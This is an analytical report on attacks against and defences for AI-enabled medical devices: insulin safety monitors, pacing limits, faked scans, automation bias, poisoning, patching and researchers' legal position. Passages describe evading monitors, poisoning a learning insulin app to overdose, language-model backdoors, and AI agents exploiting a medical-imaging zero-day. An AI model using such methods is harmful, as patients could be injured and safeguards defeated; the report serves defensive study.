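Another check compares the change in the patient's glucose with the change the software expects. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the system pauses insulin, and after two hours it hands control to the patient. A single false reading of 250 mg/dL followed by a true reading of 100 would look like a steep fall and trigger the pause, but the system might already have delivered some insulin. In 90 days of use by one person, the readings breached some level of this check 9 percent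 of the time. Exercise explained all five long episodes in the week the team reviewed.

That person was the only one to use the full system for insulin delivery. Six students used only the alarms, which predict glucose 15 minutes ahead from the last 20 minutes of readings. Over two months, their average time below 70 fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent, about 16 minutes less a day. The study had no comparison group and included no attacks. One participant stopped receiving alarms on a canoeing trip because the separate alarm app got its data over the internet, so the team built the alarms into the core insulin-delivery app. The detector in *Learning from the Good Ones* also needs a connection because it screens glucose readings in the cloud.

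### Monitors that predict harm

A safety monitor checks a controller's commands while the device is running and intervenes before they cause harm. Homa Alemzadeh's group at the University of Virginia has developed several for insulin delivery. In simulation, the group's earlier monitor, described in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), outperformed monitors based only on medical guidelines or only on machine learning.

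KnowSafe, the group's later system, also corrects the dose. Neural networks predict the patient's glucose up to two hours ahead. If glucose looks likely to leave the safe range, a planner finds a gradual route back, and another network calculates the doses needed to follow it. The developers built medical rules into the training so the networks learn to avoid impossible jumps in glucose and unsafe corrections.

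The team simulated attacks and faults in the controllers of 20 patients. Without a monitor, the patient's glucose would have become too high or too low in 6,545 simulations. KnowSafe prevented this in 92.8 percent of them, compared with 50.9 percent for the medical rules alone and 52.7 percent for a version without the rules. Glucose fell below 70 in 44 simulations and never below 54, the threshold for more severe low blood sugar. The monitor intervened unnecessarily in 5.4 percent of harmless simulations but caused no new harm.

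These results assume that the monitor receives true readings even when the controller doesn't. If an attacker changed a reading from 100 to 250 mg/dL inside the controller, KnowSafe would still receive 100 and could block the dose. If the attacker changed the reading before it reached either of them, KnowSafe would need a separate detector. The one tested with it compares readings with predictions and adds up the differences. It caught sudden changes within a few readings, and the slow changes it missed were too small to cause dangerous doses. The success rate fell to 88.7 percent, and the share of simulations with glucose below 70 rose from 0.7 to 3.5 percent. The main experiments only added 32 or 64 mg/dL to the glucose value or set it to 175, so they did not test a change from 100 to 250.

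The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the design and paused whenever an attack would raise an alarm. Every patient stayed in the safe range. This is a harder test than a fixed attack, but a more capable attacker might search for inputs that mislead the monitor's own networks.

The tests measured KnowSafe's speed on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and compared its glucose predictions with records from real patients, but no patient used it. Its networks need retraining when the patient's body or equipment changes, so the manufacturer would have a second learned system to update and protect.

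### Signal restoration and control barriers

In *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) considered an attacker who has stolen valid credentials for a heart-pacing device. Authentication can't stop this attacker's commands, so the researchers combined two defences that don't depend on it.

One safeguard repairs damaged heart recordings with a denoising autoencoder, a neural network trained on pairs of damaged and clean signals to turn the damaged version into the clean one. A second safeguard, a control barrier function, restricts commands according to how close the patient is to danger. It has a maximum heart rate of 140 beats per minute. As the heart rate approaches 140, the function allows it to rise more and more slowly, so that it never exceeds the limit. If a command breaks this rule, the function replaces it with the closest one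 allowed.

When the simulated attacker requested 300 beats per minute, the filter reduced the command to 140. With the researchers' chosen constants, the rule is:

0.8(*u* − 75) ≤ 0.8(*x* − 75) + 0.8(140 − *x*)

Here *u* is the pacing command, *x* is the current heart rate and 75 is the resting rate. The two *x* terms cancel, leaving *u* ≤ 140. The tested version is therefore a fixed cap, like the dose limit above. It also has no lower bound, so a command to stop pacing would pass, which could be fatal for a patient who depends on the device.

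A model that classified heart recordings was 95.8 percent accurate on clean signals and between 32 and 52 percent accurate on signals with added noise, electrical interference or a gap of a third of a second. After a neural network restored the damaged signals, the model was 91.5 to 94.1 percent accurate. But the network fills a gap with a plausible heartbeat based on its training, which could hide a real irregular beat.

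The researchers tested all of this in simulation, on 100 two-second extracts from four public recordings. They used Google Colab, an online programming service, without a pacemaker or patients. They report a total processing time of 2.09 milliseconds, but give the filter's share as 1.33 milliseconds in one place and 0.05 in another, so its speed on a real device is uncertain. They suggest the method could extend to insulin delivery. It might clean up a noisy glucose signal, but a smooth false rise to 250 would not look damaged, so the method might not correct it.

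### Can clinicians spot a manipulated image?

A clinician is the last safeguard for most imaging devices. In a study by Mirsky and colleagues, all three radiologists mistook fake tumours for real ones most of the time. Later studies have tested more readers on other kinds of image.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to add signs of cancer to normal mammograms and remove them from abnormal ones. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1 percent of the cases it had originally read correctly. The model missed 42 of 44 cancers that had been erased and classified 209 of 319 normal images with added signs of cancer as cancerous.

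Five breast imaging specialists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and caught between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes. Experience didn't seem to help, since the specialist with 14 years caught 29 percent and one with seven years caught 71 percent. The team then showed them 100 fakes beside the originals and repeated the test with new images. Two specialists improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44 to 27 percent. Two also became worse at recognising genuine images. The specialists judged only whether each image was real, so the study doesn't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed.

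Faking a medical image no longer requires a specially trained network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two commercial image generators to make 1,280 chest X-rays and mixed them with 320 real ones. Four radiologists identified 45 percent of the fakes, but only 34 percent of those the generators had based on a real, healthy X-ray. They also judged 7.6 percent of the real images to be fake. Forgeries are presumably rare in hospitals, so at that rate nearly every image radiologists flagged there as fake would be real.

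A second opinion from another AI system may not solve this. In the study of 17 radiologists described earlier, GPT-4o was 85.1 percent accurate on a set that included its own fakes and 75.5 percent accurate on a set that included another generator's (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The radiologists scored between 62 and 78 percent on the second set, RSNA reports.

### When review repeats the model's error

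A radiologist can still see a tumour that an adversarial example hides from the model. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues therefore expect experts to catch these attacks more easily than images with altered anatomy. But this works only if the radiologist forms an opinion without relying on the model.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists genuine mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist would be in a very similar position after a successful adversarial attack. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The study used no real AI system,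 and users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong this often.

In another mammography study, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent when they worked alone to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. At those rates, if an attacker hid 100 cancers from the model but not from the radiologist, the radiologist would miss 32 more of them than if working alone.

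False alarms can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 percent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3 percent without AI. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

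Hospitals can make review more independent through the way they use the model. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three arrangements:

- The model replaces one of two radiologists. The other can read the image without seeing the model's answer, which gives the most protection.
- The model sorts patients by risk before a radiologist reads the images. A cancer that it wrongly sorts as low risk may get less attention.
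- The model advises the radiologist during the reading. This is the arrangement most exposed to the bias that Dratsch and colleagues measured.

A hospital that prefers the third arrangement could require radiologists to record their opinion before they see the software's output, though this would take some extra time.

If an attacker has altered the stored image, even an independent reader needs separate evidence, such as earlier scans, the patient's history or a signed copy from the scanner. Someone who takes insulin at home could check a surprising glucose reading against how they feel or a finger-prick test, but a wrong reading may give them no reason to doubt it.

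### Repairing a device after sale

Once a manufacturer finds a flaw, it has to deliver a repair without giving attackers a way to install their own software. It can digitally sign each update so that the device rejects forged ones, but signing doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the signing key or the manufacturer has unknowingly signed a poisoned model.

Reverting to an earlier version is often the fastest repair. The device should accept an old version only with the manufacturer's current authorisation, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. After data poisoning, the manufacturer must also work out which versions are clean. If it retrains a model every three months and discovers the poisoning nine months after it began, the last three versions may all be affected, and the last clean version may not support a hospital's newest scanner.

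The lasting repair is to remove the poisoned data and retrain from a clean starting point. This is much easier if the manufacturer has recorded where each image came from. Removing most of the poisoned samples may sometimes be enough. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models, a backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, though a medical image model might behave differently. Hospitals may also need to recheck patients whom the poisoned model cleared, because updating the model won't find cancers that it has already missed.

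Any repair can introduce new errors. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes looking for them by running two versions of a dosing algorithm on the same real patient data and comparing the results over 24 hours. The method handles modest differences between versions, but it can't reliably predict how the body would respond to drastically different doses, so it doesn't simulate catastrophic failures. It would also miss a backdoor if the recorded data didn't contain the trigger. A design like GlucOS makes updates easier to check because the manufacturer can replace the learned model without changing the limits around it.

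Retraining a model can change its diagnoses, so regulators may want to examine the new version before it is used on patients. A predetermined change control plan avoids a separate review for each expected change. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry, and the regulator approves the plan with the device. A plan for a mammography model might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays above 88 percent, but it would not cover changing the model to detect a different disease.

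Such a plan could let a manufacturer replace a poisoned model quickly, but only if it covers that kind of retraining. It could also help an attacker if the approved tests measure only ordinary accuracy, because a model with a backdoor would pass them. A safer plan would also require checks on new data and tests by people who did not train the model.

### Fixed models and models that keep learning

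A fixed model stays the same until the manufacturer releases an update. Hospitals on the same version run identical models, so testers know what they are examining and the manufacturer knows what to revert to. Its weaknesses also stay the same, which gives attackers time to study them, and its accuracy may decline as patients and equipment change.

A model that keeps learning can adapt to these changes, but anyone who can influence its input may also influence its future behaviour. Suppose an insulin app learns how far one unit lowers a patient's glucose. The true figure is 50 mg/dL, but for several weeks an attacker sends readings that stay too high after each dose, and the app's estimate falls to 30. The attacker then stops, so a check on later readings would find nothing wrong. When the patient's glucose next reaches 200, the app computes a dose of (200 − 110) / 30 = 3 units instead of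 1.8, which is enough to lower it to 50 instead of the target of 110.

The manufacturer could keep the estimate within, say, 20 percent of a value set by the patient's doctor. For an imaging device, releasing a retrained model every few months seems better than continuous learning because it provides most of the benefit and lets the manufacturer inspect the data and test the result.

### Devices that nobody can patch

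Some devices never receive a repair, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed or the computer can't run a newer operating system. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite audits that found known software vulnerabilities in more than half of medical hardware in use. These vulnerabilities had gone unpatched for 3.2 years on average.

A hospital can keep such a device in service by isolating it. For example, a retinal camera running an old version of Windows may only need to send images to one server, so the hospital can put it on a separate part of the network and block all other connections and any incoming commands. Patel and colleagues distinguish these one-way links from two-way links, through which another system could change the device's settings. Medical devices also tend to behave predictably, so unusual traffic should be easier to spot from them than from an office computer.

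Isolation does not protect the data that a device is allowed to send or receive. Patel and colleagues report that in 2026 the FDA acted on a flaw in Centricity Universal Viewer, a medical image viewer, that could have let an attacker manipulate data. If a hospital permits a connection to such a system, false data can pass through it. Patel and colleagues also warn that suddenly disconnecting a device during an attack could interrupt monitoring or treatment, so staff need a manual procedure ready before they disconnect it.

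Security measures also have to suit clinical work. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven, interviewed in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), notes that ward computers often stay logged in for a whole shift because delays can affect care. If one of these computers is connected to an isolated device, an intruder at the computer could use that connection.

A hospital can't isolate equipment in a patient's home. Preuveneers, who helped design a diabetes app in 2008, would no longer treat the phone as a trusted device because it now runs dozens of other companies' apps. If a manufacturer can't patch a serious flaw in a dosing app, the patient may have to stop using it and will need another safe way to work out their insulin dose.

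## What academic researchers study, and why

University researchers ran most of the experiments described so far, and they rarely had the kind of device patients use. They worked with altered public images, simulated patients, or a substitute they had built for a commercial model whose design the manufacturer kept secret. Manufacturers can therefore find dozens of papers about some threats and almost none about others.

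### Which threats and devices get attention

Chang and colleagues first posted their survey of this research in 2024 and have since revised it. They searched ten years of security, AI and medical journals and conferences, and used Google Scholar to look for papers elsewhere. Three researchers independently read the abstract, introduction and methods of each candidate. They kept the 109 papers that studied a security or privacy problem in healthcare AI and tested an attack or a defence on at least one healthcare dataset.

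About 39 percent of the papers, or some 43, studied adversarial examples. Only about 7 percent studied availability, or keeping a model running and usable, although the ransomware attack on Elekta interrupted cancer treatment by making systems unavailable. By medical use, 36 percent of the papers concerned diagnosis from images, and 2 percent, or about two papers, concerned predicting a patient's risk of disease. The team found no attacks on AI that guides surgeons or controls surgical robots.

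Chang and colleagues call the field highly unbalanced, but most devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, so images don't seem over-studied relative to the devices on sale. Their survey also found less work on patients' own measurements, such as glucose readings, which is probably the more serious shortage for device makers.

The survey's selection rule also affects these figures, because it excludes studies that trace a flaw in a camera or phone without an experiment on patient data. It would probably have excluded the review of 15 devices by Mitra's team. The survey is therefore a better guide to research on models than to research on whole devices.

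### Attack papers and defence papers

Chang's team lists 35 papers in its table of defences, eight of which also appear in its table of attacks, but gives no total for attacks. If all 74 other papers in the survey presented attacks, 82 papers would contain an attack, or 2.3 for every paper with a defence.

That ratio depends heavily on what counts as a defence. Four of the 35 papers are only about explaining a model's answers, including one on a model that estimates the age of a patient's brain. Without those four, the ratio rises to 2.6. Three of the eight papers in both tables describe altering medical images so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Chang's team counts this as an attack on availability because it ruins training, and as a defence because it can stop a company from using patients' images without permission. Research on attacks that would shut down a hospital's model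 therefore accounts for even less than the 7 percent.

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified papers on AI security in general, not only in medicine. Among the papers cited in 16 surveys, 644 were attacks and 518 were defences, a ratio of 1.24. Security journals and conferences had published 189 attacks and 90 defences, while AI venues were almost balanced, with 332 attacks and 297 defences. Computer vision conferences were an exception among the AI venues, with 4.6 to 17 attacks for each defence. Medical imaging research borrows many of its methods from computer vision, so it may have the same imbalance.

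Zhang's total depends heavily on which surveys are included. A survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a survey of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates were removed, the overall ratio of attack to defence papers was 1.40. It would have been 1.10 without the survey of black-box attacks and 1.92 without the one on certified robustness.

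Zhang also gave each paper a single label based on its main contribution, so the study in which Levy's team broke five medical defences would probably count as an attack paper. A manufacturer choosing a defence would still find it very useful.

### What healthcare workers think attackers can do

Chang's team asked the 106 healthcare workers in the survey mentioned earlier whether the threat models in this research matched their experience. The team recruited the workers through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and required an approval rate of at least 90 percent on earlier surveys. About a quarter of the workers were nurses and 12 percent were physicians. Nearly 40 percent had more than ten years of experience.

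The questionnaire took about 15 minutes. Respondents said where they had encountered AI at work and how realistic they found eight scenarios, such as a patient faking data to gain benefits or criminals spreading malware. They also rated how feasible it would be for seven kinds of person to obtain five capabilities on their own, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). The table gives the average ratings for four of the seven kinds of person.

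| Capability | Patient | Healthcare worker | Cloud provider | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach or alter training data | 2.19 | 4.78 | 4.92 | 5.14 |
| Reach the model's parameters or design | 1.96 | 3.25 | 4.69 | 4.94 |
| Alter the data the model reads | 2.40 | 4.58 | 4.53 | 5.18 |
| Obtain the model's recommendations | 4.93 | 5.65 | 4.75 | 5.32 |
| See the model's explanations | 3.90 | 5.09 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

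Researchers typically assume that a cloud provider is "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the model correctly but may look at patients' data. The respondents thought a provider could also alter training data and inputs. Chang and colleagues write that criminals usually have no direct control over a model or its training data, but the respondents rated criminals as the most able to reach both. The respondents may have assumed that a skilled criminal can break into anything.

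The low ratings for patients make sense for a hospital scanner but not for an app like d-Nav, which lets patients enter their own glucose readings. Most respondents probably had hospital software in mind, since 64 percent had encountered AI in electronic health records and 47 percent in administrative work. Relatively few had encountered it in medical imaging, the area that researchers study most.

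These ratings don't measure how often attacks happen. The feasibility questions were about what a person could do, not whether anyone would want to. News about ransomware could raise a rating like 5.18 even if nobody had ever attacked a model. Staff also can't report an attack they mistook for a faulty sensor. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to check a representative sample of device failures for signs of tampering.

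### Why researchers choose these subjects

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of these researchers about how they choose their topics, so explanations for their choices rest on indirect evidence, which is stronger for some explanations than for others.

Access to data is the best-supported explanation for what researchers study. Chang and colleagues point out that privacy laws protect patient records and most datasets are private, so researchers have to use public ones. They set out to test realistic threats in neglected areas, but they too used public image collections and a test version of a medical records system. In one experiment, they gave the attacker full access to a model that answers questions about medical images, and the model's accuracy on X-rays fell from 70 to 17 percent. In the example they illustrate, the attack makes the model call an X-ray an MRI scan.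 This is a real failure, but a radiologist would already know which machine had produced the image.

There is also direct evidence that outsiders struggle to learn how commercial products work. In their list of 15 devices, Mitra and colleagues marked at least seven of the model types as best guesses. They also read the public summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the FDA for AI-enabled devices. For more than 65 percent of the devices, the summary either did not explain how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the team considered inadequate. Manufacturers may have done security work that they left out of the summaries, so this figure is better evidence that they disclose little than that they neglect security.

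The cost of buying devices probably also discourages research, but this is an inference, because none of these studies compares the costs of testing a device and a downloaded model. A student with an ordinary computer can attack a small public X-ray model many times for almost nothing. Testing a complete device may require buying it and its sensors, replacing anything that breaks, and checking that the law permits the test.

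Cost can be an obstacle even for software-only research. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (2025) proposes tests that need only consumer hardware, free models and invented patient records, which do not require ethics board approval. More people could then do this research, but their experiments would resemble a working clinic even less.

Conferences may favour attack papers because it is easier to show something new with an attack than with a defence. Zhang argues that an attack paper needs to show only one failure in one system, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and attacks without much loss of accuracy. A defence can also lose its value as soon as someone breaks it. The higher share of attack papers at security venues fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Zhang did not compare acceptance rates and researchers may submit fewer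 defences to those venues.

It is also plausible that researchers get little reward for replicating studies, but nobody has measured this in this field. For example, later researchers tested new kinds of fake images, which make for a more original paper, rather than repeating Mirsky and colleagues' small trial of tampered CT scans.

Security and medical researchers also tend to publish in different places. Chang's team collected more than 4,200 articles, about 700 a year, from major medical journals to see where AI was being used in healthcare between 2020 and 2025. They found only 10 to 20 papers a year on the security and privacy of healthcare AI. The two groups assumed different threats and studied different technologies. For example, security researchers had largely overlooked generative AI, which medical researchers had taken up quickly.

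Medical journals could narrow this gap through their reporting rules. TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, and CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of AI, do not include security analysis, so a medical researcher can follow both without considering an attacker. Separate journals may cause the gap, but this is only an inference.

### Do published attacks help?

Published attacks are most useful when they stop people from relying on a defence that doesn't work. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* got past seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. A manufacturer that had adopted one of those seven would have relied on protection it didn't have. Research on attacks can also show that a threat is weaker than people thought. Zhang cites a survey of attempts to reconstruct private training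 data in federated learning, which found some of these attacks less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested.

Research on a device's ordinary software can lead directly to repairs. In 2020, university researchers in Singapore published a group of flaws called SweynTooth in software for Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range, low-power radio link. The FDA warned that the flaws could affect pacemakers, glucose monitors and ultrasound equipment, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices*. By then, some chip makers had released patches, while device manufacturers were still working out which products were at risk. A chip maker's patch helps patients only once the device manufacturer has tested it and sent it out. Even so, particular companies learned from the research what to fix, and the fix did not make any diagnosis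 less accurate.

Laboratory work on altering pixels has had no comparable result. Between 2018 and 2026, Finlayson and Kohane, Bortsova's team, Wang's team and others fooled models that read retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue samples. No manufacturer seems to have publicly changed a product in response. The researchers mostly attacked models that they had trained or downloaded, so there was usually no product to patch. The main remedy, adversarial training, is also expensive and can make a device less accurate. Zhang notes that companies have little reason to publish their defences, so some manufacturers may have used the findings privately.

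Critics of this research doubt that real attackers would use such methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes work by Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, who could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. Many adversarial examples depend on gradients, which show how each part of an input affects a model's answer. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), there is still no concrete evidence that an intruder has used gradients to get past software that monitors a network. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model, like those in the phishing pages described earlier, are more practical.

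*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real attacks, mostly from a collection maintained by MITRE. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In other cases, ordinary security measures could have prevented most of the harm. These three papers show that a successful demonstration is weak evidence of a common threat. However, they are not about medicine, and a clinic that commits insurance fraud might have better reasons than a network intruder to learn how to fool a particular model.

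Zhang accepts that a new field needs attack research first, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. But researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade, and the gap between attack and defence papers widened between 2017 and 2022. Zhang also considers the objection that the real need is engineering work to turn existing defences into products, and concludes that the field needs both this and more public research on defences.

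An attack paper seems most useful to manufacturers when it could change a design decision. Bortsova and colleagues' experiments did this by showing how much an attack weakens when the training data is private or the models start training from different points. Another demonstration that someone can fool a public chest X-ray model would add little. A test of a complete insulin system, from the glucose sensor to the pump, would be useful even if the attack failed, because it would show which safeguards worked.

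### Whether AI makes this research cheaper

AI tools have made it much cheaper to search software for flaws. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Forescout, a security company, searched ten versions of the software that connects equipment to a network. Manufacturers use this software in products including medical devices and industrial machines. Forescout's tool, built around Anthropic's Claude models, found 312 distinct possible flaws. Researchers confirmed 99 of them, including 66 that nobody had reported before. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 to run, or about $12 to $23 for each confirmed flaw.

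The analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, whereas Forescout had spent roughly nine months analysing code by hand in an earlier project. The actual saving was smaller than this difference, because the 90 hours exclude the time spent building the tool. The earlier project also covered more software, including seven of the same ten versions, and the company used its records of past investigations to decide what the tool should look for. A university group starting from nothing would save less time, but probably still a great deal.

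Forescout also tested 50 AI models on security tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. In 2026, every model completed basic vulnerability research tasks, which 55 percent of models had failed a year earlier, and half could write a working attack without help. Even beginners can now find vulnerabilities with AI. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes finding a critical one in a website plugin in six hours with two free AI models, despite having no coding experience.

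Medical software is among the targets. In October 2026, Google said its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). Google did not name the vendor.

Attackers can use similar tools. In September 2026, Amazon discovered an operation, which it linked to China, against universities in East Asia. AI agents had taken about 11 minutes to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a free program for labelling medical images, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). The agents gained full control of a university server, and MONAI Label still had no patched version when The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) covered the attack in November. Researchers use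 such programs to prepare training data, so an intruder on one of these servers might be able to poison that data. However, MONAI Label is not a medical device, and the operators had told the agents to gain access to the machines, not to alter images.

AI agents can also test medical models. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit. The agent had to write its own code for two attacks that try to change the model's answer, a test of whether the model reveals whose records were in its training data, and a check on the model's confidence scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 36 of their audits correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 audits cost about $47 in total. Claude could audit the six models in about 25 minutes. The estimate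 for a person is weeks, though the study did not time anyone doing the work by hand.

The study tested agents on small models that predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of numbers, and the instructions set out each attack step by step. It therefore shows that agents can carry out a known audit cheaply, but it doesn't show that they can work out how to attack an unfamiliar device.

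Hardware remains a separate expense, and an AI agent can't lower the price of an insulin pump or recruit radiologists for a trial. The TechRadar opinion article *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* argues that flaws in physical equipment still require specialists. Cheap AI tools may even draw researchers further towards open code and public models, where the tools are easiest to use.

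The audit also requires a copy of the model and suitable patient data. A manufacturer has both, so it could audit every new version for a few dollars, while most outside researchers would still have to test a substitute.

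## Access, legal protection and payment for people who find flaws

Outside researchers who want to test a real device have to obtain one, stay within the law while examining it, and decide whom to tell about any flaw. US law now tolerates much of this work, but manufacturers rarely pay for it. The existing rules also suit ordinary software bugs better than weaknesses in machine-learning models.

### From buying a device to publishing a flaw

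Security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts went through the whole process with pacemaker programmers, the computers clinicians use to change an implant's settings. These computers contained no machine-learning model, but a researcher testing an AI-enabled device would go through much the same steps.

In 2017, Rios and Butts reported that used device programmers cost $500 to $3,000 on auction sites and home monitors $15 to $300. Used equipment may be broken or out of date, and it may also hold patient records, as one of their programmers did. New devices can be harder to get, because many need a prescription or come with a contract that forbids taking the software apart.

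Testing can ruin the device. It can also expose the researcher to a lawsuit or a criminal charge, particularly if it involves bypassing a digital lock or connecting to the company's servers. The researcher gains knowledge that manufacturers, conference organizers or criminals might value.

The usual next step is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time, often 90 days for ordinary software, or once a fix exists. In early 2017, Rios and Butts told Medtronic that its CareLink 2090 programmer installed updates without checking for a digital signature, so an attacker could supply a malicious update. Medtronic at first considered the risk acceptable. Rios and Butts demonstrated the flaw at a security conference in August 2018, and Medtronic disabled the programmer's internet updates that October, about 21 months after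 the report.

During such a wait, the finder earns nothing and may lose credit to someone who publishes first. Publishing builds the finder's reputation and often leads to paid consulting work. But publishing before a fix exists can help attackers and provoke the manufacturer to sue.

### What US law permits

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people from bypassing a digital lock on copyrighted software, even on a device they own. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. The first exemption for security research, in 2015, covered implants and their home monitors only if no patient was using them or would use them later. The 2018 version was no longer limited to particular types of device.

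The exemption now allows good-faith security research on any lawfully acquired device. The researcher must test for or correct a security flaw, work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such devices safer. Research on someone else's computer or network needs the owner's or operator's permission. The exemption covers only bypassing the lock, so a researcher who shares the tool used to do it may still break the law.

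The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, creates a separate risk for researchers. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, which it defined in nearly the same words as the copyright exemption. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

This policy does not bind state prosecutors or other countries, and the department can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. It also does not stop a manufacturer from suing under the same act or for breach of contract. A researcher who buys an insulin pump and tests it on a bench is fairly safe from federal charges, but one who sends test readings to the pump maker's cloud service without permission is less safe, because the company could argue that the tests put other patients at risk.

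### Research on AI models and the 2024 copyright ruling

In the Section 1201 rulemaking that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of generative AI systems, for example whether they produce biased or sexually explicit output. The panel at the April hearing included HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and groups representing copyright owners, according to the transcript (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024).

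The Copyright Office rejected the proposed exemption for AI security research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, accepted that trustworthy AI matters but thought Congress or another agency should address it, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. In the Register's view, the researchers' real difficulty was that companies control access to their online platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, had supported an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research.

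The Register's point about platforms seems right for a model in the cloud. A researcher who sends it altered skin photographs through an ordinary account does not bypass a lock, but the company can close the account. The refusal matters more for an encrypted model stored on a device. A researcher who breaks the encryption to look for adversarial examples could probably rely on the security exemption, if a court agreed that a weakness to manipulated inputs is a "security flaw". A researcher who breaks the same encryption to learn whether the model misses more cancers on dark skin would have a much weaker case, because that question is about accuracy and fairness.

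All existing exemptions with renewal petitions continued unchanged in 2024, according to Copyright Alliance's *U.S. Copyright Office Activities in 2024*. Exemptions last three years, so the next ruling is due by October 2027. If the Office keeps to its previous timetable, it will hold hearings in spring 2027. Supporters of an AI exemption would need better evidence by then. The Register recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence favours it, a standard restated in the final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Examples of device research that the lock itself had prevented would help more than complaints about closed accounts.

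### What manufacturers' programmes cover

Manufacturers can reduce some of the legal risk to researchers by giving permission for testing in advance. Large device makers such as Medtronic, Philips and Siemens Healthineers publish rules for testing and an address for reports, and US law now requires makers of new connected devices to have a disclosure process. Many manufacturers with such programmes promise not to sue people who follow the rules, but this promise can't bind anyone else, such as the hospital that owns the device or the company that hosts the cloud service.

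A bug bounty pays people who report security flaws, usually more for more serious ones. Bounties are common among software companies, but most large device makers seem to offer only public credit.

Device-testing events give researchers access to devices for a few days. At the Biohacking Village, part of the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, manufacturers bring devices and engineers, and visitors test the devices under agreed rules. Visitors pay nothing for the devices and have the owners' consent. However, manufacturers choose which devices to bring, and a weekend is too short for some kinds of work.

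Programme rules generally refer to vulnerabilities in products or services without mentioning machine learning. The table shows how a manufacturer would probably apply such rules to different findings.

| Finding | Likely treatment under ordinary rules |
|---|---|
| A coding error lets an intruder in | Covered |
| The device accepts false readings from an unauthenticated meter | Covered if the fault lies in the device, but the company may send the finder to the meter's maker |
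| A slightly altered scan changes the diagnosis | Unclear, because the company may call it a limit on accuracy |
| Someone could poison the training data | A written warning is acceptable, but a live test would break rules against altering data |
| Repeated queries can copy the model | Unclear, because the test may break limits on traffic or reverse engineering |

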